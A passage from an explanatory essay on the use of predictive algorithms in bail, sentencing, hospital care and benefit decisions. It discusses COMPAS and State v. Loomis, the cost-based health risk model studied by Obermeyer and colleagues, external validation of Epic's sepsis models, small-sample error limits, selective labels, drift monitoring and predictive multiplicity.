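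Psychologists and doctors had much the same argument in the 1940s and 1950s. The psychologist Gordon Allport denied that a delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending just because 80% of such delinquents do. He wrote that this delinquent either will or will not reoffend, for reasons in his own life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill disagreed with this objection. He thought that if every patient were truly unique, a doctor's experience would be as useless as a statistician's table, since both consist of what happened to earlier patients.

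Hill's reply is convincing about prediction. A judge who thinks a defendant will flee is generalising from other defendants, whether or not she counts them. The reply is less convincing when the question is whether a mother had a good enough excuse for missing a deadline, or how much blame a getaway driver deserves. Those questions can't be answered from past frequencies, and the case for having a human decide them is much stronger.

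Binns also recognises that individual justice has drawbacks. It can conflict with consistency and equal treatment, and an organisation may apply human judgement unevenly. For instance, if an agency looks closely only at cases where somebody complains, it will still apply the general rule to people too ill or frightened to complain.

### A good prediction may not identify the best action

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) that comparisons between people and formulas often concern the wrong task. They define *predictive optimization* systems as those that use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and base a decision on the prediction. The definition covers COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, but not a formula that applies hand-written eligibility rules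 for a benefit.

The most important objection from Wang and colleagues is that predicting an outcome correctly is not enough to decide what to do about it. A college may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but extra tutoring will not keep her if she is leaving to move to another city. A decision can also change the outcome. For example, there is evidence that setting higher bail makes reoffending more likely. Kleinberg and colleagues had argued in separate work that some policy problems require only a prediction, just as deciding whether to carry an umbrella requires only a forecast, because the umbrella has no effect on the rain. Wang and colleagues found that none of the systems they examined dealt with a problem of that kind.

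This objection applies less to the bail simulation than to many systems, because jail prevents most crimes against the public while it lasts. But the simulation's only options are jail and release, so it cannot show whether help with getting to court would have worked better than either, or how weeks in jail affect a person afterwards.

Wang and colleagues also doubt that social outcomes are predictable enough. They cite research by Dressel and Farid in which COMPAS, which had access to 137 facts about each defendant, was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. A simple model using two facts did almost as well. A tool can also perform poorly in a new place. In some areas that adopted the Public Safety Assessment, another pretrial tool, the rate of violent reoffending was less than a tenth of the rate in the data used to build the tool, so courts detained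 too many people.

Their other objections concern proxy targets, unequal error rates between groups, people who change their behaviour to get a better score, and the cost of real appeals, which reduces the savings that developers promise. Wang and colleagues examined eight important systems and found concrete or partial evidence for all seven objections in each. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default and that developers should have to prove otherwise. Developers should need the strongest proof when a public body makes the decision, the person has no alternative, the consequences are severe, and the decision imposes a burden instead of awarding an opportunity.

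The 56 combinations are weaker evidence than they sound, because many rest on studies of similar systems or on the researchers' own analysis. The finding about untrained people shows that COMPAS adds little, but not that judges do better. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative were worse. They suggest alternatives such as simple published categories and lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard, though they doubt that lotteries would suit bail.

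### A human decision or a better machine decision

Some lawyers have concluded that people should have a right to a human decision, and European data protection law contains a version of one. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) examines four possible justifications. A human might be more accurate across the population. The person affected might have an interest in taking part and giving her reasons. A machine decision might be insufficiently reasoned or too little tailored to her. Automation might also have wider effects on society, such as a shift of power. Huq concludes that none of these justifies a general right. He argues in part that people are involved in both kinds of decision, since somebody designs and trains every machine, so the dispute is better understood as being about when people take part.

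He would instead limit machines according to what they can do. In his view, an employer should not use one to evaluate staff if nothing measurable tracks how well they do their jobs, and nobody should use one for decisions that require an ethical judgement. For other decisions, he proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would also protect due process, privacy and equality.

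Two of Huq's examples show that people can be harmed both when an automated system is abandoned and when it is relied on. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a highly effective model for finding defective water pipes. People then chose where to dig and found defective pipes at a far lower rate. In Arkansas, Catherine Taylor was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into the result.

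Flint supports Huq's proposal, but Taylor's case shows that calibration alone would not be enough, because a well-calibrated check could still be wrong about her. Calibration also does not equalise errors between groups, as the dispute over COMPAS showed. In 2016 ProPublica journalists reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. Its defenders answered that its scores were about equally well calibrated for both groups.

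Both statements can be true. Suppose a perfectly calibrated score has only two values, 20% and 60%, and a court detains everyone who scores 60%. In a group of 1,000 people, 500 of whom score 60%, the court detains 200 of the 600 who would not reoffend, or 33%. In a second group of 1,000, only 200 of whom score 60%, it detains 80 of the 720 who would not reoffend, or 11%. When the rates of reoffending differ between groups, no ordinary imperfect score can be calibrated for both and produce equal error rates. Huq's proposal therefore depends heavily on what he includes under due process and equality.

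### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known argument for letting people override a formula. In his example, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, so a statistical table gives a 90% chance that he will go this Friday. But he has just broken his leg, which the table doesn't take into account. Anyone who knows about the injury should predict that he will stay at home.

Meehl accepted that experts sometimes notice such things, but he ended his book with the words "always the actuary will have the final word." He thought somebody should count how often experts are right when they claim to have found an exception, and ignore the experts if they do worse than the table.

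Even a fairly good expert can introduce more errors than she corrects when she overrides a formula. Suppose a formula is right in 80% of cases and a judge overrides 100 of its recommendations. If she picks them at random, she corrects about 20 errors and introduces about 80. To improve accuracy, she has to find cases in which the formula is wrong more than half the time. That threshold changes if one kind of error is worse than the other. If jailing someone needlessly does four times as much harm as releasing someone who then offends, it is worth releasing a group of people the formula would jail when more than 20 in 100 of them would not offend. Cen and Raghavan's concern with harm therefore fits within Meehl's method, because it changes how many mistaken exceptions a court should tolerate.

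Angelova and colleagues carried out the count that Meehl asked for. In the city they studied, judges saw a risk score and a recommendation but could override it. The researchers compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have produced if it had released the same share of defendants, so a judge was not marked down just for being strict or lenient. They estimated the missing outcomes by comparing judges who had received similar cases.

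On average, overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done no worse by choosing their overrides at random. The judges who did better than the algorithm also generally reduced the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk, so their greater accuracy did not make their decisions less fair.

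Both groups of judges used the recorded facts in similar ways. The better judges appear to have owed their advantage to relevant information that the algorithm lacked, as expected from the broken-leg argument. The weaker judges seem to have seen exceptions where there were none. After hearing a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to jail low-risk defendants. The better judges largely ignored such events. They were no more experienced than the weaker judges, but far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

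These results come from one city and depend on a statistical estimate of what jailed defendants would have done if released. Bail law there also allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which makes it easier to say that a judge was wrong. A similar comparison would be less informative for sentencing, because judges then have other aims, such as punishing in proportion to blame. There is some evidence that people can recognise a faulty prediction. In a study that Angelova and colleagues cite, workers on a child maltreatment hotline were more likely to override recommendations that the software had calculated incorrectly.

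A court that followed Meehl strictly would ignore a judge with a poor record even when she had found a decisive fact that the formula left out. It would be better for the court to assess the reason she gives. A statement that the defendant was in hospital on the day he missed court is specific and checkable, and the formula did not include it. A feeling that he seems unreliable has none of these features. Courts and hospitals can accept exceptions of the first type more readily and record both types to see which turn out well.

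### What the Loomis limit achieves

In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but admitted driving the car later that day, and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including attempting to flee a traffic officer. The sentencing court consulted a COMPAS risk assessment and gave him six years in prison and five years of extended supervision. Loomis argued that using the assessment violated his rights to an individualised sentence and to accurate information, and that it unconstitutionally took account of his sex. He could not examine how the score was calculated because the method was a trade secret.

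In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It held that using sex as a factor made the score more accurate and so served a non-discriminatory purpose. It also reasoned that Loomis could have denied or explained the information that went into the report. But it held that a score may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, and that judges should receive warnings about the score's shortcomings.

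The limit does prevent a court from handing such a decision entirely to software. It requires a judge who can hear facts that the score omits and who is responsible for the result.

It is unclear whether requiring a score to be only one factor among several limits its influence. Suppose the other considerations are evenly balanced and a high score tips the judge towards prison. The score has changed the outcome, although she can truthfully say that it was one factor among several. Angelova and colleagues observed a similar effect in bail decisions. Judges were free to disagree with the recommendation, but release rates fell sharply at the point where it switched from release to detention. Defendants just above and just below that point posed almost the same risk, so the recommendation itself decided some cases.

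The limit also doesn't help a judge decide how much weight to give a score. Cen and Raghavan quote a criticism in the *Harvard Law Review* that judges cannot know how far to discount the assessments without more meaningful information about them. Loomis had a comparable problem. He could correct his criminal record, but he could not argue that the formula gave it too much weight or that his case differed from those the score was based on. The limit would have little effect unless judges also received an estimate of the score's uncertainty for the particular defendant and had to give reasons that would support the sentence without the score.

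### Four questions to ask first

In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) propose that organisations answer a set of high-level questions about whether a predictive task is legitimate before they build anything. Wang and colleagues list 27 questions. Four questions cover most of the dispute described here.

1. Is the decision about a future event or an existing fact? If the fact already exists, someone should find it out. A prediction can help to choose whom to check, but the check should settle the case.
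2. Would more facts change the decision? If one obtainable fact could reverse it, someone has to ask for that fact before acting.
3. Can the decision be undone? The harder it is to reverse, the more certain the decision-maker should be before imposing the harm.
4. Is the human alternative better? The comparison should be with the people who would actually decide, including how much they differ from one another.

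A man of 70 has atrial fibrillation. A blood thinner would lower his risk of a stroke but raise his risk of serious bleeding, and a guideline based on his predicted risk recommends it. A prediction is useful because a stroke is a future event. Whether he bled heavily last month is an existing fact that could reverse the recommendation, and his doctor can ask him about it. He can stop taking the drug, but neither a stroke nor a bleed in the brain can be undone, so holding back is not the safe choice it might be in court. Research by Abaluck and colleagues gives little reason to trust doctors' unexplained departures from the guidelines. The prediction should therefore set the default. The doctor should depart from it for a reason she can name, such as the recent bleed, and the patient remains free to refuse.

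A woman awaiting trial may have a score that puts her at high risk of missing court. That is also a future event, but the score depends partly on two hearings she missed last year, and the reason she missed them is an existing fact. If she was in hospital, the score overstates her risk. If she is jailed, a court cannot give back those weeks, and she may lose her job or home. A judge might not decide better than the algorithm, since most judges in the bail research made worse decisions when they overrode it.

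Whether a risk score may settle the case should depend on whether it favors release or detention. A low score could reasonably be enough for release unless the file contains a specific concern, such as a threat to a witness. A high score should lead to a hearing, where the judge asks about the missed court dates and considers whether reminders or transport would be enough. She should order detention only if she can point to facts that support it apart from the score. Some people released under this rule will miss court dates, and a court that adopts it has to accept that in advance.

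## Testing the system before and during use

A court that releases defendants with low risk scores needs evidence that the scores are reliable for the defendants it will see. The first thing to check is whether the model predicts the right outcome. Developers usually measure accuracy against the same outcome they trained the model on, so a model trained to predict the wrong outcome can pass every later test.

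### Checking the target

The best-known failure of this kind comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so software picks the candidates. By industry estimates, health organisations apply such software to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used programs.

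The researchers had access, rare for outsiders, to the model's inputs, its scores, the outcome it predicted and the patients' medical records. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores, and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

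The software did not use race. It took a patient's age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs from one year's insurance claims and predicted her total medical costs for the next year. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to have medical costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. An auditor who checked calibration against cost would have approved it.

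Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the scores with the patients' health. At the 97th percentile, where selection became automatic, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney tests also showed that the Black patients were sicker. This happened because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because of obstacles to getting care and worse experiences with doctors. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of automatic selections from 17.7% to 46.5%.

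The comparison by race exposed the fault, but it can affect anyone. A white patient who skips appointments because she cannot get time off work also has low costs, so she may get a low score even if she is very ill.

The researchers next trained three models on the same hospital's data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The table shows what each model's top 3% of patients accounted for in the following year.

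| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target and reasonably well on the others, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first row to the last.

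Doctors had discretion over who joined the programme, but they did little to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have made that share 18.3%, and the difference could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised it to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

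That was an experiment on existing records, so it does not show that any patient got better care. The new target is also still a proxy. A chronic condition counts only after somebody has diagnosed it, so a patient who never sees a doctor still looks healthy. The programmes are also based on the assumption that extra nursing would help the sickest patients most, which is not necessarily true.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the model would have passed a conventional validity test, because cost is easy to measure and predicts the use of care well. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) has developers ask whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs, but it is easy to answer yes. A more demanding test is to choose a second measure that is closer to the purpose of the decision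 and was not used in training, then see how people with the same model score compare on that measure. An agency that trained its fraud model on past investigations could compare the model's scores with the results of full reviews of randomly chosen claims.

### Testing where the system will be used

A model with a sensible target may still fail on new patients. *External validation* means testing a finished model on data from a different place or period than the data used to build it.

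Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, shows why a hospital needs this test. Early treatment saves lives, but the condition is hard to recognise as it develops. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, built a model that gives each patient a new sepsis score every 15 minutes, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

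Epic reported the accuracy of its sepsis model as the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63.

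Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model produced alerts for 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 843 of the flagged patients, about 12%, had sepsis, and most of them were already getting antibiotics in time. Wong, Otles and colleagues report that the model flagged just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from how sepsis and its onset were defined. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, published by Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), Karandeep Singh explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The model was therefore learning to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the federal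 government's and removed scores that came after a clinician had already acted. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought its definition had little clinical use. A hospital buying an alarm needs to know how well it detects sepsis that clinicians have not yet noticed.

Michigan's result was no better a guide to how the model would perform at other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that external tests of the same model gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. After comparing nine hospitals in one network, researchers suggested that such models may be most useful where patients are less severely ill, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

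Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. To compare the health systems, they set each one's threshold at the score that caught 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed.

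| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of a reliable early score | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version outperformed the old one everywhere it was tested, and this time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to what independent researchers found. The new version also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores recorded before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

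The differences between sites still matter. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but four out of five flagged patients there did not develop sepsis, mainly because sepsis was rarer there than at the other sites. The last row of the table also matters. The model cannot score patients reliably in their first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded those who met the definition of sepsis before then. Of every 100 sepsis cases at Michigan, about 30 had no usable score, and the model caught 60% of the other 70, or about 42.

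Results also depend on what counts as a correct alert. If an alert is correct whenever the patient develops sepsis later in the stay, staff must respond to four to eight alerts to find one case. If it is correct only when sepsis begins within 12 hours, they must respond to 21 to 35. A hospital that puts patients on a watch list could use the first figure, but one that sends a nurse to the bedside after every alert needs the second.

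Wong, Currey and colleagues did not test whether the alerts saved lives. Every site had also adjusted the model first, so the results provide little evidence about how it performs at hospitals that install it unadjusted. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) describes evaluations of the new version as still limited. In August 2025 Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the new model, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

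The safest local test is a silent trial: the hospital calculates scores but hides them from staff, then compares them with what happened. Ideally the researchers would have tested both versions this way, but the four health systems already depended on the alerts. A hospital should therefore run this test before staff start to rely on the system.

### Errors in small groups

The next step is to check calibration and both kinds of error separately for different groups of people. A score usually cannot pass the calibration and error checks at once, as the dispute over COMPAS showed, so whoever runs the test should decide beforehand which failure matters most. For a sepsis alarm, it is probably a missed case, and for a fraud flag, a wrongful accusation. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) notes that researchers have not agreed on a quantitative method for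 routinely checking deployed models for bias.

Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the sepsis model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Performance varied with how common sepsis was in each group, and they saw no other major differences. But some of the groups were very small. Only 30 of MetroHealth's 1,200 encounters with Asian patients involved sepsis, so there were only 30 cases there for checking whether the model missed sepsis in Asian patients.

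If the system caught 18 of the 30 cases, exactly the 60% expected, the true rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 77%. For white patients, with 1,129 cases at the same hospital, the range would be about 57% to 63%. A tester needs roughly 390 cases in each group to have a good chance of detecting a drop from 60% in one to 50% in the other. The four health systems together had only 198 cases among Asian patients.

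A test with no errors can be even more misleading. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest error rate still reasonably consistent with an error-free test is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

| Cases checked without an error | Error rate that is still plausible |
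|---|---|
| 7 | up to 35% |
| 30 | up to about 10% |
| 300 | up to about 1% |
| 3,000 | up to about 0.1% |

MetroHealth had only seven sepsis cases among patients in its "other" race category. Even if the model had caught all seven, it might still miss a third of sepsis cases in that group. The 3/*n* shortcut gives 43%, which is too rough for a group that small, but it works well for about 30 cases or more.

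The rule applies only if the cases are a random sample and somebody knows the right answer for each. Three hundred easy cases chosen by the vendor would not support a 1% limit on the error rate for ordinary cases. A single error in 300 cases raises the plausible limit to about 1.6%.

Several hospitals can pool their cases, but pooling can hide a problem at only one of them. A hospital can also collect cases for longer, but its patients may change in the meantime. Testing more groups makes false alarms more likely. A tester who checks 20 groups at the usual 5% level should expect about one to look bad by chance. When there are too few cases, the tester should report that the result is inconclusive, and specialists should read the individual cases. Two models that pass every group test may still disagree about the same person.

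### Outcomes nobody sees

All these tests assume that somebody eventually learns the right answer, but often the decision itself prevents anyone from learning it. Suppose a court releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 70 of those released commit an offence. The court knows that 10% of the people it released offended, but it doesn't know what share of the 300 it jailed would have done so. That share could be 10% or 60%, and the court's records would be the same. An insurer that refuses a treatment also doesn't find out whether the patient would have benefited. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*, where a label is the recorded outcome of a case.

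Retraining can make a model's errors worse. If a model wrongly refuses people with a certain condition, none of them is recorded as a success, so the data used to train the next version contains no evidence that would correct the mistake.

The sepsis research has a milder version of the problem. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both a laboratory culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated therefore counted as not having it. If the model also missed it, the records would show a correct prediction.

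The most direct remedy is to audit a random sample of refusals. Suppose an agency refuses 2,000 benefit claims in a year and fully re-examines 200 of them, chosen at random. If 24 (12%) turn out to be wrong, the agency has probably refused about 240 people wrongly, with a plausible range of roughly 160 to 350. Random selection is needed because reviewers who look only at suspicious refusals cannot estimate the total. The sample also needs to be large enough, since an agency that re-examined only 30 refusals and found no mistakes could still have refused about 190 people wrongly.

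That audit takes staff time but puts nobody at risk, because eligibility is a fact an investigator can already establish. A future outcome is harder to audit, because someone has to reverse the decision and wait. An insurer could pay for a random sample of the treatments it would normally refuse, then compare those patients with the ones it refused. Because the sample is random, the comparison would show whether the treatment helped. The insurer would pay for some useless treatments, and some patients would suffer side effects without benefiting. A court running a similar audit would have to release some people it believed to be dangerous, who might then harm others. It could limit the audit to defendants just above the threshold and exclude anyone who had made a specific threat, but it would learn nothing about the people it left out.

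Courts can avoid that risk by using existing differences between decision-makers, as the bail researchers did. Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 similar defendants. The strict judge releases 600, of whom 30 offend, and the lenient judge releases 800, of whom 70 offend. The lenient judge releases 200 more people and 40 more offend, so about 160 of those extra people do not offend, though the strict judge would have jailed them.

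This costs little beyond the analysis, but it needs many cases, random assignment, and a lenient judge who would release everyone the strict judge would. The comparison also gives no information about the 200 people whom both judges jail. It works only because the judges are inconsistent, so an agency that replaces its staff with one automatic rule removes the variation it would need to test that rule.

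An organisation can also follow up the people it refuses. Six months after refusing a treatment, an insurer could check whether patients had paid for it themselves, gone to an emergency department or won an appeal. This takes staff time and access to private records, and it misses people who have moved or changed insurer and can't be reached, some of whom may have done worst. If a patient gets worse after a refusal, that does not prove the treatment would have helped. Patients who paid for it themselves are probably richer, and successful appeals are weak evidence about people who never appealed. Follow-up is still worth starting with, because it can uncover serious harm without changing anyone's decision.

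### Monitoring for drift and knowing when to stop

A model that passed its tests can later become less accurate, which is called *drift*. The people it judges may change, a laboratory may replace its equipment, or an update elsewhere may alter the program, as one did in the UK liver scheme in 2019.

Some signs of trouble appear immediately. Suppose a model normally flags 5% of a hospital's 2,000 patients each week, or about 100 people. Chance will rarely take that number below 70 or above 130, so if the model flags 160, someone should investigate that week, without waiting to see which patients become ill. The hospital can check for missing inputs just as quickly. But a steady number of flags doesn't show that the model is flagging the right patients. To check that, the hospital has to compare scores with outcomes, which can take months.

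Accuracy also varies by chance. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) cites a COVID-19 diagnostic model whose AUC stayed around 0.70 during 19 weeks of use, ranging from 0.66 to 0.74. This variation could be drift or chance, depending on how many patients each period included. Monitoring reports should therefore give the number of cases beside every percentage.

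Alerts can distort the data too. If an alert prompts staff to treat an infection early enough to prevent sepsis, it looks like a false alarm. An alert may also lead a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the definition of sepsis relies on, which makes the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model's introduction, which makes a large distortion of the second kind less likely. They say the problem has no standard solution. A hospital could withhold alerts for a small random group of patients to see what happens, but some of those patients might miss a useful warning.

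Before launch, the organisation should write down which results will require stopping the system, who can order the stop, and how staff will make decisions without it. Staff need to keep practising working without the system. The health systems that could not switch off their sepsis alerts for a silent test would presumably also find it hard to switch them off after a failure.

A stopping rule based on accuracy has to allow for chance. Suppose a hospital expects its alarm to catch 60% of sepsis cases, but in one month it catches only 18 of 40, or 45%. The alarm's true catch rate is plausibly between about 29% and 62%, so it may be working as expected. If it catches 72 of 160 cases over four months, also 45%, the range narrows to about 37% to 53%, and the hospital can be fairly sure that something is wrong. By then the alarm has missed 24 more patients than expected. Stopping the alarm after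 every bad month would often switch off a working system, but waiting for near-certainty would put patients at risk. A reasonable compromise is to review the missed cases after the first bad month and suspend the alarm if they share a cause or the next month is no better.

Other faults justify stopping the system without any such calculation. If an input has failed, the scores may be meaningless. If the target is wrong, retraining the model on newer data will repeat the mistake. The organisation should also stop if it no longer receives the outcomes it needs to check the system, unless the staff who would take over are known to do worse.

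### How often hospitals carry out these checks

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey of American hospitals. In 2024, 71% used predictive models built into their electronic records. Those hospitals reported the following checks.

| Check | At least some models | All or most models | Don't know |
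|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models rose in one year from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. Very few hospitals said they did no checks. The number that did not know whether they did is more worrying, because the survey went to the person who knew most about each hospital's information technology.

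These figures probably make testing look better than it is. Only about half of the hospitals responded, although Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to allow for this. The hospitals also described their own work, and a "yes" does not show how thorough a check was. Even a hospital with only 30 sepsis cases in a group could truthfully report that it had tested for bias. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports from the following year's survey that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI and 41% used AI to recommend treatments, but it does not cover testing.

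An earlier analysis of the 2023 survey, described in Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, found that hospitals using models to predict risks to inpatients were more likely to test them locally than hospitals using models for billing or outpatient follow-up. The researchers suspected that hospitals wrongly regard administrative models as less risky. The model that used cost to stand in for health need would have been easy to mistake for an administrative tool.

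Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to report local tests of accuracy and bias. They also see fewer patients, so even a hospital that tests carefully may need years to collect enough cases to test a subgroup. A vendor or a network of hospitals could pool their results, but each hospital would still have to check its own threshold.

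## Measuring how firm a prediction is for one person

A hospital with enough cases can learn how often its model is wrong about women over 70. But a doctor can't tell from that error rate whether the prediction for one such woman is firm or could easily have come out differently. One way to find out is to rebuild the model many times and see whether her prediction changes.

### Many models with the same record

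Predictive multiplicity can arise whenever a model makes mistakes, because another model can make the same number of mistakes about different people. Suppose two models each decide 100 benefit claims and get 80 right. Their decisions will match on every claim if they get the same 20 wrong, but will differ on 40 claims if none of their mistakes overlap. The agency will use only one model, so in the second case 40 claimants' results depend on which model the developer happened to keep.

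Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, recommend a way to search for the other models, which can be used with any type of model. The developer first finds the most accurate model she can. She then trains many more, varying both the data and the settings, such as the maximum number of successive questions in a decision tree. She varies the data by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing cases at random from the original records and putting each one back before the next draw, so that some cases appear several times and others not at all. She tests every model on the same fresh cases and keeps those whose accuracy is within a chosen tolerance of the best. Researchers call the models she keeps a *Rashomon set*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime.

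The *conflict ratio* is the share of these models whose decision about one person is in the minority. If *n*₁ models refuse a claim and *n*₀ grant it, the ratio is the smaller of the two numbers divided by their sum. If 70 of 200 models refuse the claim and 130 grant it, the ratio is 70/200, or 0.35. A ratio of 0 means all the models agree, and 0.5 means an even split.

Two models drawn at random from those 200 would disagree about this claimant roughly 46% of the time. All the models learned from the same records and may share a mistake, so the ratio of 0.35 is not the probability that the decision is wrong. The ratio would also be 0.35 if 130 models refused and 70 granted, so an official needs to know which way the majority went and whether the model in use is part of it.

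The tolerance has a large effect on the result. In their main experiments, Frohnapfel and colleagues kept models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best. One task was to predict from American survey data whether somebody had a job. The best decision tree was right 77.6% of the time, so a tree that was right 67.6% of the time still counted as comparable. In 1,000 cases, the best tree would make 224 mistakes and the weaker one 324. A claimant whose conflict ratio is 0.35 has a weaker complaint if the models that gave a different prediction were mostly the less accurate ones.

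The researchers used tolerances of two and five points in other tests, and in one series they set the tolerance so that at least 200 of 2,000 models would qualify. There is no agreed rule for choosing the tolerance. An agency could first set it at the largest loss of accuracy it would accept in the model it uses, then halve it and check how much the ratio changes.

Varying the training data matters more than training a huge number of models. Frohnapfel and colleagues created artificial data in which half the cases were pure toss-ups, so a good set of models should split evenly on them. When they trained 10,000 models on identical data and varied only the settings, the models behaved alike and much of the expected disagreement did not appear. Two hundred models trained on resampled data came close to the correct level of disagreement, falling noticeably short only where it should have been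 highest.

Frohnapfel and colleagues also compared their retraining method with an algorithm that can list every good model of one simple type. On records of defendants from the COMPAS dispute, the algorithm found more than two million models, which disagreed on 52% of the defendants. Retraining produced only 500 models, but they disagreed on 48%. These percentages count a defendant even if only one model dissented, so the researchers suggest also reporting the share of people whose ratio exceeds a higher threshold. A ratio of zero does not guarantee that every good model agrees about a person, because the developer may not have trained the one that would have disagreed.

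### 1,500 models for medical images

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 neural networks to classify five types of medical images: abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, scans of the retina and chest X-rays. The main experiments used 1,000 networks, 50 for each combination of image type and one of four network designs. The networks in each group of 50 had the same design, training images and settings, and differed only in the random starting values of the last layer.

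The accuracy of networks in one breast ultrasound group varied by up to 16 percentage points, but in the researchers' main statistical comparison, only two of the 1,000 networks differed detectably from the best in their group.

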